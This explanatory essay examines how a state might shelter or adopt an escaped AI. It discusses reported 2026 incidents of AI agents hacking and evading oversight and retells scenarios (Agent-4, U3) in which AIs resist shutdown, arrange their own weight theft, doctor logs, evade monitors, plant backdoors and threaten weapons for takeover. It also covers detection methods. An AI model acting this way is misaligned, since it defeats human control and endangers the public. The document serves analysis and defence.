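# States that shelter or adopt a rogue AI system for strategic advantage

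## What it would mean for a state to shelter a rogue AI

A state shelters a rogue AI when its government knowingly protects an AI system that has escaped the control of the company that built it. The government might let the system run in one of the country's data centres and refuse foreign demands to switch it off. In return, it would expect help against its rivals, such as stolen secrets or software for attacking their networks. Governments have long sheltered people such as hackers and defectors on similar terms. As of the start of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have done this for an AI, so writers on the subject rely on scenarios, the AI incidents of 2026, and the history of human fugitives. The most detailed scenario concerns an escaped system called Agent-4.

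### Rogue AI, weights and exfiltration

A *rogue AI* is an AI system that keeps running and acting outside the control of its developer and of anyone authorised to stop it. This definition depends on control, whatever the AI's goals. An AI can be *misaligned*, pursuing goals other than those its developers or users intended, and still halt when ordered to. It could also go rogue while pursuing the task it was given.

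A United Nations scientific panel on AI uses a similar definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises the panel's September 2026 report, which describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military AI, adds that people must be able to interrupt the system within the time the task allows, since a stop order that takes effect after the shipment has left or the missile has been launched does not give them control.

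The systems in question are large language models, which consist mostly of *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and the copy works as well as the original. *Exfiltration* means moving the weights out of the developer's systems without permission. A spy, a dishonest employee or, in principle, the AI itself could do this. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, so a government that wants one of these models can get it without sheltering a rogue AI.

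A model's weights can't act on their own. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an AI agent is a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and so determines what it can do. An escaped model would have to bring a harness with it, rebuild one, or find a host willing to supply one.

### What one copy needs in order to run

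It would also need *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the electricity to run them. This sets language models apart from computer viruses, which cost their authors almost nothing to spread. *On the Loose*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls running costs the one intrinsic limit on how far escaped agents could multiply, because each copy has to find and pay for its hardware.

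A state would need only modest hardware to run a single copy of a rogue AI. Leading developers mostly keep the sizes of their models secret, but a model with one trillion parameters can serve as an illustration. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, its weights fill about 1 terabyte. The chips need to hold all of the weights in their own fast memory, because fetching them from a disk for every word of output would be far too slow. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight of them. Eight hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves around 128 for the model's working memory. The amount of working memory it needs grows with the length of the text and the number of tasks it is handling.

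A standard server of this type contains the eight chips needed to run one copy of the model and draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the memory needed, reducing the requirement to four chips with some loss of quality. At 16 bits, the model would need two servers. A large group of agents working at once would need more machines, but not one each, because one copy can serve several agents in parallel.

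Training a successor takes far more computing power than running an existing model. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model less than half the size of the one in the example, took about 31 million hours of chip time on H100s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. A single eight-chip server would need some 440 years for the same job, and Meta finished it in months by using more than 16,000 chips. A government could therefore keep an escaped AI running in a locked server room, but to help it build a better version of itself, it would need a large data centre, which is hard to buy quietly or to hide.

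Without a patron, an escaped AI would have to earn money to keep running. Hyperdimensional expects such agents to take online piecework at falling prices, and many of them to turn to crime. An AI would not need this income if a government supplied its server and electricity.

### Toleration, sheltering and adoption

Every copy of a rogue AI runs on physical chips, and nearly all chips are in some country's territory. A *host state* is a state whose government knows that a rogue AI is running on the state's territory or computers. A country is a victim rather than a host if the AI runs there without its government's knowledge, for example by secretly taking over a hospital's servers.

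Governments that do know can be involved to very different degrees. Suppose that an escaped model is renting servers, under a false company name, in a commercial data centre outside the capital:

- *Toleration* is knowing and not acting. The intelligence service discovers the tenant and informs the president, and nobody does anything about it.
- *Sheltering* is actively protecting or supplying the system. The government moves the model to an army data centre, gives it power and more chips, and tells the foreign developer that no such system exists.
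- *Adoption* is using the system and accepting its acts as the state's own. The country's cyber command gives the model targets in a rival's power grid, and the government publicly defends the attacks.

A government can tolerate a rogue AI without deciding to, simply by delaying action, so it may end up doing so before anyone has weighed the danger. The boundary between sheltering and adoption is also blurred. A government that secretly uses the model and denies doing so is treating it as a *proxy*, a person or group outside the state that acts on its behalf, usually so that the state can deny involvement.

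Denial matters because of *attribution*, which has two meanings. In intelligence work it means finding out who did something, while in law it means treating an act as the act of a state. An agency might trace an attack to a particular model in a particular building and still lack legal grounds for holding the government responsible.

### How far the incidents of 2026 went

Talk of "rogue AI" spread widely in 2026, but the term covered events with little in common. In October, Sourbut (2026) distinguished four types in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, because he worried that people who lump them together will overreact to some and underreact to others. *Breaking in* means gaining unauthorised access to a system by technical means or by trickery, as human hackers do. *Breaking out* means leaving an environment built to confine the AI. Sourbut says both have happened, and his running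 example is the attack that OpenAI's test agents made on the AI company Hugging Face in July. He regards the other two types as hypothetical but perhaps near. In a *full escape*, the AI would run where its developer could not reach it. In *insider infiltration*, it would work against an organisation from a trusted position inside it.

A foreign government can shelter a rogue AI only after the AI has fully escaped, meaning that a copy of its weights exists outside the developer's machines. Until then, the developer can shut the AI down, and the foreign government has no copy to protect.

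The economist Samuel Hammond draws nearly the same line. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that he distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves from a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that definition, the July agents merely misbehaved. Hyperdimensional does call them rogue, but it agrees that they did not copy their weights or try to obtain other compute. As a last resort, someone could have walked up to OpenAI's machines and cut the power.

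Some people reject even the milder label. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, notes an article published that month which denied that the models had gone rogue at all. By contrast, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. If he is right, the agents met the definition of a rogue AI for a time, on hardware that still belonged to OpenAI. Neither view implies that they ran on anyone else's hardware.

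Another incident went less far. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, so they did not have to break out of a closed system. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing odd data transfers.

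Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, alongside the institute's announcement in early August, OpenAI disclosed another incident in which its models had hacked companies. Astral Codex Ten mentions a case in which Anthropic's model Mythos also broke out, hacking its way to the open internet and then, unasked, posting details of its exploit on several obscure public websites.

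On 16 October, three American agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance on such events, which they call "control incidents". Eurasia Review paraphrases the term as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach task limits or human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. The actions of an escaped system operating on its own in a country that merely tolerates it could still fit this definition, but they would no longer fit once the host began choosing the system's targets, because an adversary would then be directing it.

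### The report on "sovereign agents"

On 4 November, Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) covered a report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Hayum is a research assistant in its technology and national security programme, according to CNAS's profile *Ben Hayum*. He calls the agents that broke their limits over the summer "persistent". A *sovereign agent*, in his usage, would go further than those agents did by acquiring its own compute, replicating across networks and resisting attempts to shut it down.

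*Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie cel mai mare pericol*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, sets out several ways Hayum thinks an AI agent could come to keep itself running. Somebody could instruct it to survive. It could receive a task so long or difficult that it never ends. Or it could work out that staying in existence is the best way to complete its mission, whatever the mission is. As an example of the first signs, Hayum cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could pay for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human help. The developers' claim is thin evidence that the system worked. Hayum concedes that agents were still limited at the time, but adds that they have improved considerably since.

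The report makes eight recommendations, including testing for sovereign behaviour in secure environments and liability for people who build and launch sovereign agents. *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, also lists an American-led international effort to limit the release of open-weight models. Digi24 and Novosti both describe the danger as an AI with no fixed location, spread so widely that no one can find a way to switch it off. If a state sheltered an AI, other states might instead know exactly where it was running but be unable to reach it because that state's government stood in the way.

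The wider news has not produced a case either. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into stories about agents that exploited weak containment, badly configured tests, a failure of trust between software and the machine hosting it, and a controlled study with a decoy target. None involves a government protecting an AI. A state that had taken in an escaped AI would have good reason to hide it, so the public record can rule out an open case but is much weaker evidence against a secret one.

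### The principal-agent problem

A government that took in a rogue AI would want it to do useful work, and would then face what economists call a *principal-agent problem*. One party (the principal) needs another (the agent) to act in its interest, but the agent knows more and wants something else. An "agent" in this sense can be a person as well as software.

A homeowner who hires a builder faces a small version of the problem. The builder knows how skilled he is but the owner does not, which economists call *hidden information*. Once work starts, the owner cannot see whether the builder is skimping on cement, which is *hidden action*. An inspector would help, but inspectors charge money and cannot see behind finished plaster, so *monitoring is costly* and never complete.

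A government that sheltered a rogue AI would be guessing about a system that somebody else had built. Even a developer can be unsure why its own model misbehaves. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but said it was uncertain.

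There is also a documented example of hidden action. Astral Codex Ten describes a test in which Mythos came across the answer key on a misconfigured machine. Anthropic happened to be trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation showed the model considering how to cover its tracks. One such reading is weak evidence about what models do in general, but it gives an idea of how hard monitoring is. Anthropic had the weights, the specialists and the experimental tool, and Astral Codex Ten still attributes the discovery to luck.

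## A scenario in which a dozen governments host an escaped AI

Agent-4 comes from *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), an AI Futures Project story of about 6,000 words. Steven Veld wrote it as a fellow of MATS, a programme in Berkeley that trains AI safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. He and his colleague Eli Lifland helped choose the story's events and consider them at least plausible, while Veld presents them as what he thinks is most likely.

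The scenario begins in January 2027 because it is a variation on *AI 2027*, the group's earlier and better-known story, and Veld kept the original dates to avoid changing too many things at once. When the team published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but 2027 is not its median forecast. Veld expects events to unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, provided that AI improves very quickly once it can do AI research itself.

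Veld changed how the AI behaves. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a leading American company called OpenBrain discovers that its model Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and Agent-4 lets it happen. Kokotajlo now calls that a flaw. In the new version Agent-4 resists, and OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. Veld also made some smaller changes. Aligning an AI is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AIs are better at persuading people. Their persuasiveness matters a lot once foreign governments enter the story.

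### The arranged theft

By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and far better at hacking than the top experts. Its long-term goals conflict with those of its developers, and it knows it has to hide them. It sees a significant chance that OpenBrain will find out and retrain it or shut it down, so it makes plans to leave.

Agent-4 treats copying its own weights to computers outside OpenBrain as a last resort, because it would then have little compute, no innocent explanation if the company caught it in the act, and no powerful ally. A real AI might not reason this way. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a rival variation by other writers, Agent-4 breaks out openly and without a state's help, into a world where weaker AIs have been copying themselves across the internet since mid-2026. Mid-2026 has now passed without a publicly known case of that kind.

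Veld's Agent-4 uses China instead. Chinese hackers have already stolen an earlier OpenBrain model, which the Chinese company DeepCent retrained and renamed Deep-1. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it only has to let the next attempt succeed. In early October the hackers take a full copy of Agent-4's weights. They don't know they had inside help, and OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft.

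DeepCent's staff give the copy to Deep-1 to study and tell it to be careful. By this point Deep-1 is running most of the company's research, and it is misaligned too. It gets around the company's monitoring, starts a few copies of Agent-4, talks to them, and agrees to work with them. The Chinese government believes it is examining a stolen American model and does not know that Deep-1 is now cooperating with that model.

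This alliance is one of the less plausible steps in the scenario. In the comments under the AI Futures Project post, a reader asked why Deep-1 would trust a smarter system that had already deceived its own developer. Veld replied that Deep-1 expected American models to overtake it anyway, and that Agent-4 could refuse to help unless it got full cooperation, since it could escape elsewhere. He conceded that a more gradual merger would have been more rational, and that he might have misjudged which AI had more bargaining power. If Deep-1 had reported Agent-4's approach to its human supervisors, the arranged theft would only have moved Agent-4 from one locked laboratory to another.

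On 10 October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about Agent-4's misalignment. The US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the rival American company Elaris Labs, to test each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, and human scientists can't reach a firm conclusion from the results. The President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, judging that it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

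Experts in China, with some steering from Deep-1, suspect that Washington got rid of Agent-4 because it would not support American dominance. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because it can't rule out sabotage and partly because its own model, now called Deep-2, has learned a great deal from Agent-4 and is nearly as capable. It keeps the weights in case it changes its mind. The first government to hold Agent-4 drops it within weeks, having already got most of what it wanted. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 copies itself to a handful of cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

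### The letter to foreign leaders

The United States and China could each give up Agent-4 because they had other powerful models. Most countries have none, and Agent-4 turns to them next. On 5 November it arranges for its weights to appear on the software-sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub, on BitTorrent and on dozens of underground forums. Any government with enough chips can now run it. Agent-4 then writes directly to the leaders of several dozen countries.

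Agent-4 opens its letter by saying that the Americans shut it down for refusing to be their tool. It grants that the leaders have good reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. Within a year, it claims, the Americans will have built a superintelligence far beyond Agent-4 and will use it to reduce every other country to a client state or dissolve it. Agent-4 says that governments that host it could keep pace for a while and press Washington to stop, while countries that decline will fall behind those that accept. It also says that hosts would have full visibility into its activities and could shut it down if it ever acted against the national interest. To leaders who might be open to it, Agent-4 adds that it can also be useful for personal and political gain.

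Agent-4 admits that it isn't fully trustworthy, which gets its readers to compare it with the United States instead of judging it on its own. A foreign government can verify some of that comparison, such as the size of the American lead in data centres, but not what Washington intends to do with the lead. It also can't determine why the Americans shut Agent-4 down, because they published only a redacted version of the test report and even the full results were ambiguous.

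A host could partly verify the promise of full visibility. It would own the servers, so it could record every command the model ran and every message that went in or out. Understanding the records would be much harder, because Agent-4 reasons in what the scenario calls *neuralese*, an internal code that people can't read like text. DeepCent's monitoring failed to catch the two AIs talking, and a ministry in a country with no leading AI company would probably do worse.

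Engineers can easily test the plug on the first day by cutting the power and watching the model stop, but an early success is poor evidence that a shutdown would work in the sixth month. The test shows only that the host can stop the copies in that building, while other copies keep running in countries that received the same letter. Pulling the plug also becomes more disruptive as the police and the army come to depend on the system. In the story, Agent-4 hides backdoors in military software, so switching off its servers would no longer remove its influence.

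Agent-4's usefulness would be the easiest thing for a government to check, since it could give Agent-4 a few jobs and judge the results. The government would learn little about Agent-4's loyalty this way, because a disloyal AI waiting for a better opportunity would also do small jobs well.

The offer of personal gain is worse for the country than for the leader. A president who wants help staying in power can see whether Agent-4 is providing it, and if it is, he has a reason not to look closely at anything else it does. Citizens can't see what their president has given Agent-4 in return, which adds a second principal-agent problem to the one between the government and the AI.

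### The American response

The United States responds in the second half of November with threats and an offer. It threatens any government that harbours Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of diplomats and wide trade restrictions, which it will strongly encourage its close allies to copy.

The United States offers a *Sovereign Compute Fund*, setting aside 15 per cent of its AI compute for other governments to share. Countries that join can use the most powerful version of Elara-3 and adapt it to their needs, although the United States doesn't guarantee them access to later models. In return, they must let American auditors periodically inspect all their large data centres for Agent-4's "fingerprint", a signature that reveals which model is running. The United States also opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors.

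The United States also lets its closest allies take seats on the committee that oversees American AI development. These allies are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. They may vote only on certain high-stakes decisions, such as those that could give the United States a decisive advantage in a global conflict.

The inspections depend on a technique that may not be possible. Veld assumes that researchers working with Elara-3 have found fingerprints that Agent-4 can't disguise, but he marks this as highly uncertain. Without them, inspectors would have to verify what each data centre was computing, which is far more intrusive. The rules cover only large data centres. If Agent-4 were about the size of the trillion-parameter model described earlier, a single server could run a copy, so inspectors who could catch a government running thousands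 of copies might still miss a few running in an army basement.

The closest allies all accept quickly, and some other countries take their share of the fund. Over a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. They object that the fund would make them dependent on the United States, which could cut them off, while running a model on their own machines seems to put them in control.

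Brazil and India are surprising hosts because neither is an isolated state with little left to lose by angering the United States. Veld argues that many governments fear being left behind more than they fear Agent-4. That is a reasonable motive, but he doesn't show how a country with extensive American trade would weigh that fear against the sanctions.

### The bargain between the AIs

Agent-4 gives powerful help to hackers, terrorists and organised criminals instead of waiting for its hosts to trust it. It expects desperate governments to hand over more power. Some governments put it to work in policing and cyberdefence, and crime falls sharply. When anyone traces a crime back to Agent-4, it claims that the criminals tricked it into ignoring its own rules.

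Several hosts also use it to attack American AI projects over the internet. As war begins to look likely, many let it choose targets for their drones and missiles. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They expect to lose their advantage soon, because the United States has far more compute and is using it to improve Elara-3.

On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the strike defensive, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two AIs conclude that they probably can't provoke a war large enough to give them a real chance, so they contact Elara-3 and propose a deal.

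Agent-4 and Deep-2 threaten to use the conventional and biological weapons they have gathered, then offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get half, Agent-4 would get a quarter, and Elara-3 would hold the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which accepts. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the public part of the deal, an arms control treaty that temporarily halts AI development. A new AI called Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret division of the universe.

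The host governments fare badly. In the decades after the deal, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian regimes, which learn too late what their AIs had agreed to, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Agent-4 had warned its hosts about almost exactly this outcome, then helped to bring it about. It had needed the hosts' weapons and threats only to get a deal. Deep-2 gets twice Agent-4's share under that deal, partly because China, which trusts Deep-2, is much stronger than any country hosting Agent-4.

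A commenter on the AI Futures Project post asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which the United States gives up its lead for no visible reason. Veld answered that they would have few alternatives, and that all the AIs would be using superhuman powers of persuasion to urge them to sign. This answer is weak because an AI able to talk any government into anything could explain any turn in the plot. The story is more informative where governments act on motives they already have, such as India's fear of dependence, than where an AI persuades them.

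### What the story depends on

Agent-4 can publish its weights safely only if nobody can change its goals. Veld assumes that it has perfected "goal guarding", keeping its goals intact while people try to train them away, and that it can refuse a task or deliberately do it badly. Without goal guarding, any government could download Agent-4 and retrain it into an obedient tool. DeepCent retrains a stolen model earlier in the story, although that model also turns out to be misaligned.

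One sceptical reader saw no reason to expect such stubbornness. The failures he had seen in real models, such as repeating an approach he had told the model to drop, looked like carelessness and showed no sign of private goals. Veld partly agreed in a reply to another commenter. He wrote that current models can't yet shape the world to suit their goals, if they can be said to have coherent goals at all. But he argues that almost any goal would give a much more capable system a reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources. A government that obtained an escaped model closer to today's might well be able to retrain it, and the model would then be more like stolen software than a partner with demands.

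The pace is also hard to believe. Agent-4 writes its letter in early November, the sanctions and the fund follow within weeks, over a dozen governments decide by the end of the month, and the treaty is signed by New Year. Kokotajlo calls this "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" in his comments on the AI Futures Project scenario. He still takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises his group runs, though he can also imagine the United States racing ahead and winning, or a third world war. The exercises are weak evidence because the players know they are in a game about an AI crisis and have only an afternoon to resolve it.

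The response was slower in at least one such game. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington that started from *AI 2027* and included former officials among its players. The AI went rogue conspicuously, and the players unplugged servers all over the world, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players agreed that they had lost.

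If every government took months to act, more states would probably tolerate the AI and fewer would openly adopt it than Veld describes. Sanctions and a compute fund require budgets, laws and allied consent, while a government can tolerate the AI simply by delaying. One reader went further and predicted that whoever was in power wouldn't care until it was too late. Veld said he gave a lot of weight to that possibility too.

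The hosts also need chips. In the scenario, the United States has more compute for training AI than the rest of the world combined, and after the government merges most of OpenBrain's compute into Elaris, more than 300,000 automated researchers work on Elara-3. The scenario gives no comparable figure for Iran or Pakistan. A hundred of the eight-chip servers described earlier would draw about a megawatt. If each server ran one copy of Agent-4, and each copy could handle ten agents at once, a host with that many servers would have a thousand agents. They might be very dangerous as hackers, but they would not make the country equal to the United States.

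Veld's hosts understand this, so they try to slow the Americans down instead of catching up. A commenter complained that the scenario neglected the fight over chips that would follow. Veld replied that cyberattacks could physically ruin processors, and that in a longer draft he had estimated they would slow American AI progress by about 10 per cent. He thought an attack on Taiwan, where TSMC makes a large share of the most advanced chips, was plausible but not certain. The commenter expected a much longer delay, because attackers could also target power supplies and employees. If Veld's estimate is closer, hosting Agent-4 would gain a government very little time, because a year of American progress would take about thirteen months instead.

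## Telling a stolen AI model from a sheltered one

Agent-4's hosts knew they were taking in a system with its own aims. Governments have simpler ways to use a foreign AI, such as opening accounts with the company that runs it, downloading an open-weight model, training a copy on another model's answers, or stealing the weights. A cyberattack might look much the same to its victim in every case, so anyone who accuses a state of sheltering a rogue AI has to rule out the simpler explanations.

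### Using a model through an account

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its model Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

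Human operators chose the targets and decided which data to steal, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours probing a target and preparing an attack, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The operators had lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for.

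The hackers never had a copy of Claude, so Anthropic could cut them off by banning their accounts, which it did over ten days as it found each one. It couldn't undo the break-ins, and it found signs that the group had given other teams access to the victims' networks. All of this is according to Anthropic, which doesn't explain how it tied the group to the Chinese state.

### Running an open-weight model

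No company can ban a state from using an open-weight model that the state runs on its own computers. In a possible example, the Israeli cybersecurity firm Dream published research on 12 August 2026 about an attack on an Asian government that it didn't name. The *Financial Times* identified the target as Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July.

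Dream recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the attackers ran up to eight agents at a time, in 12 waves over about four days. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

Accounts of the attack differ on how far it got. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that it moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses. Accounts also differ on how much the AI did alone. SecureWorld called the attack fully autonomous in its headline, but the ministry described a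 mixture of manual hacking and AI agents, and the security researcher Cris Thomas told reporters that somebody still had to choose the target. Dream found internal messages in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed who was responsible.

The agents ran on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source platforms that can work with either an open-weight model or one rented from a company. If the attackers rented their model, its developer could have cut them off, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but only the attackers could have stopped an open-weight model they ran themselves.

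### Training a copy

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it during the campaign.

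None of the three accused labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with them and used the accusation to argue for American limits on chip exports. It warned that foreign companies could pass the copied abilities to armies and intelligence services, but it didn't claim that the Chinese government had ordered the campaigns.

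A distilled copy is a new model with its own weights, so nothing has escaped from the original developer. Whoever trains the copy also strongly influences how it behaves. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write answers acceptable to censors on subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic also thinks such copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

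### Stealing the weights

No government is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in March 2023, when somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. A government theft could have gone unnoticed, though, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

A successful thief would have the full model, which is better than a distilled imitation, and no company could switch it off. The thief's engineers could also retrain it, unless it had Agent-4's ability to protect its goals.

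### A theft that the AI wanted

Theft is much harder to distinguish from sheltering if the AI wanted the thieves to succeed, as Agent-4 did when it let Chinese hackers take its weights. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines a similar case in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. He calls it his worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and he doesn't expect AI to advance as fast as it does in the story.

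In Clymer's scenario, an AI called U3 belongs to a company, OpenEye, which doesn't know that U3's goals have drifted from the ones it was given. The Israeli intelligence service Mossad has stolen earlier OpenEye models but can't steal U3, because U3 oversees the company's security. Then U3 quietly stops doing that job and gives a compressed copy of itself to a Mossad informant inside OpenEye.

Within months U3 is running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia, although Clymer doesn't explain how it reached the last two. U3 escapes onto the internet while Russian state hackers are testing it on a hastily arranged cloud server. It earns money from remote jobs, trading and scams, and builds up computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, spread around the world. U3 later releases a plague, and Russia surrenders to it in return for vaccines and resistant crops.

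At the start, Israel could reasonably have called this a successful piece of espionage. Its agent had delivered the model, and the model worked.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a stolen AI from a sheltered one:

- *Who started the transfer?* A state starts an ordinary theft, while an escaped AI may approach the state itself. The answer doesn't settle who is in charge now, because a government could catch a runaway model and retrain it into an obedient tool.
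- *Who can stop and retrain it?* Retraining is a more demanding test than cutting the power, although a model that can fake obedience might appear to pass it.
- *Do copies run beyond the state's reach?* Other copies matter most if they work together with the one the state holds. Thousands of people may be running the same open-weight model, but usually for unrelated purposes.
- *Whose goals do its actions serve?* This is the hardest to answer, because an AI and a government can want the same thing for a long time. A model that attacks a rival's power grid on request might be obeying orders or pursuing its own plan.

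The table applies the tests to all five ways, and to a theft that the AI helped along.

| How the state uses the AI | Who started the transfer? | Who can stop and retrain it? | Copies beyond the state's reach? | Whose goals does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Nobody; the weights stay with the developer | The developer | Yes, all of them | The user's, within limits set by the developer |
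| Open-weight model | The developer, by publishing it | The state, for its own copy | Yes, but other people run them separately | Those of whoever runs each copy |
| Distillation | The people who train the copy | The same people, for the copy | The original, which the developer controls | Those of the people who trained the copy |
| Stolen weights | The state's spies | The state, for its own copy | The original, which the developer controls | The state's |
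| Sheltered AI | Often the AI | Perhaps nobody | Possibly, working with the state's copy | The AI's, and the state's while they coincide |
| Theft the AI helped along | The AI, though the spies think they did | The state believes that it can | Possibly, without the state's knowledge | The AI's, while appearing to be the state's |

The most useful test for telling a stolen model from a sheltered one is whether anyone can stop and retrain it. Thieves can stop and change an ordinary stolen model, so it is still under somebody's control. Taken literally, the definition of a rogue AI would cover that model too, because its developer can no longer stop it.

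### What outsiders could observe

Foreign governments and researchers would usually have to answer these questions from a distance. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect uncontrolled AI from open sources, such as public internet records, company filings and chatbot conversations that users post online. They interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled AI might leave. They concluded that detection is partly feasible, although nobody had tested their methods on a real case when the paper appeared in June.

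The paper's most promising lead is network activity. An agent that rents access to a leading model has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers, where somebody could notice unusual traffic. A state running the model on its own servers wouldn't create that traffic. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as systems move onto local machines. They rate the chance of spotting an AI copying itself across cloud services as low from open sources alone, but high if regulators could demand the providers' records.

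An escaped AI that pays its own expenses could be detected through its finances. The paper suggests looking for odd cloud bills, unusual purchases of computing power and cryptocurrency accounts that aren't used the way people use theirs. These signs could disappear just as a state took the AI in and began paying its expenses.

*Chips and power* reveal large operations better than small ones. The eight-chip server described earlier draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles, and nobody could pick that out from a country's electricity use. U3's 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 such servers and draw about 12.5 megawatts. Inspectors might find that many chips in one building, but U3 scatters its chips around the world. Chips and power also can't show who controls a model, because a stolen model uses as much of both as a sheltered one.

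The AI's behaviour might be a better clue. The specialists recommended looking for systems that do far more than a task requires, or that use state-level skill for a trivial aim. Great skill is a weaker clue when the suspects are a state's own hackers, who might have it without an AI. Copies in several rival countries starting to work towards the same end would be stronger evidence, since no single government could easily direct them all.

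Investigators learned most about the real cases from direct records of the attackers' activity. Anthropic had the records of what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do, and Dream had the attackers' files from Taiwan. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have no such records of the stolen copy, so it would have to hope that the thieves made a mistake or that one of them talked.

### How a thief could become a host

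A government that has just stolen a valuable model has little reason to ask whether the model wanted to be stolen. Few of its spies would want to play down their success by suggesting that the target let them in. Secrecy makes the question even less likely to come up, because Israel, China and Russia wouldn't normally tell one another about such a theft, so none would learn that the others had similar success.

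The thieves would also have trouble believing a warning from outside. In Clymer's story, rival AIs warn that OpenEye's tests for dishonesty don't work, and one accuses U3 of being misaligned. American officials ignore these warnings because OpenEye's competitors would gain from slowing it down. A developer that told a foreign government to delete the model it had stolen, for safety reasons, would sound even more self-interested.

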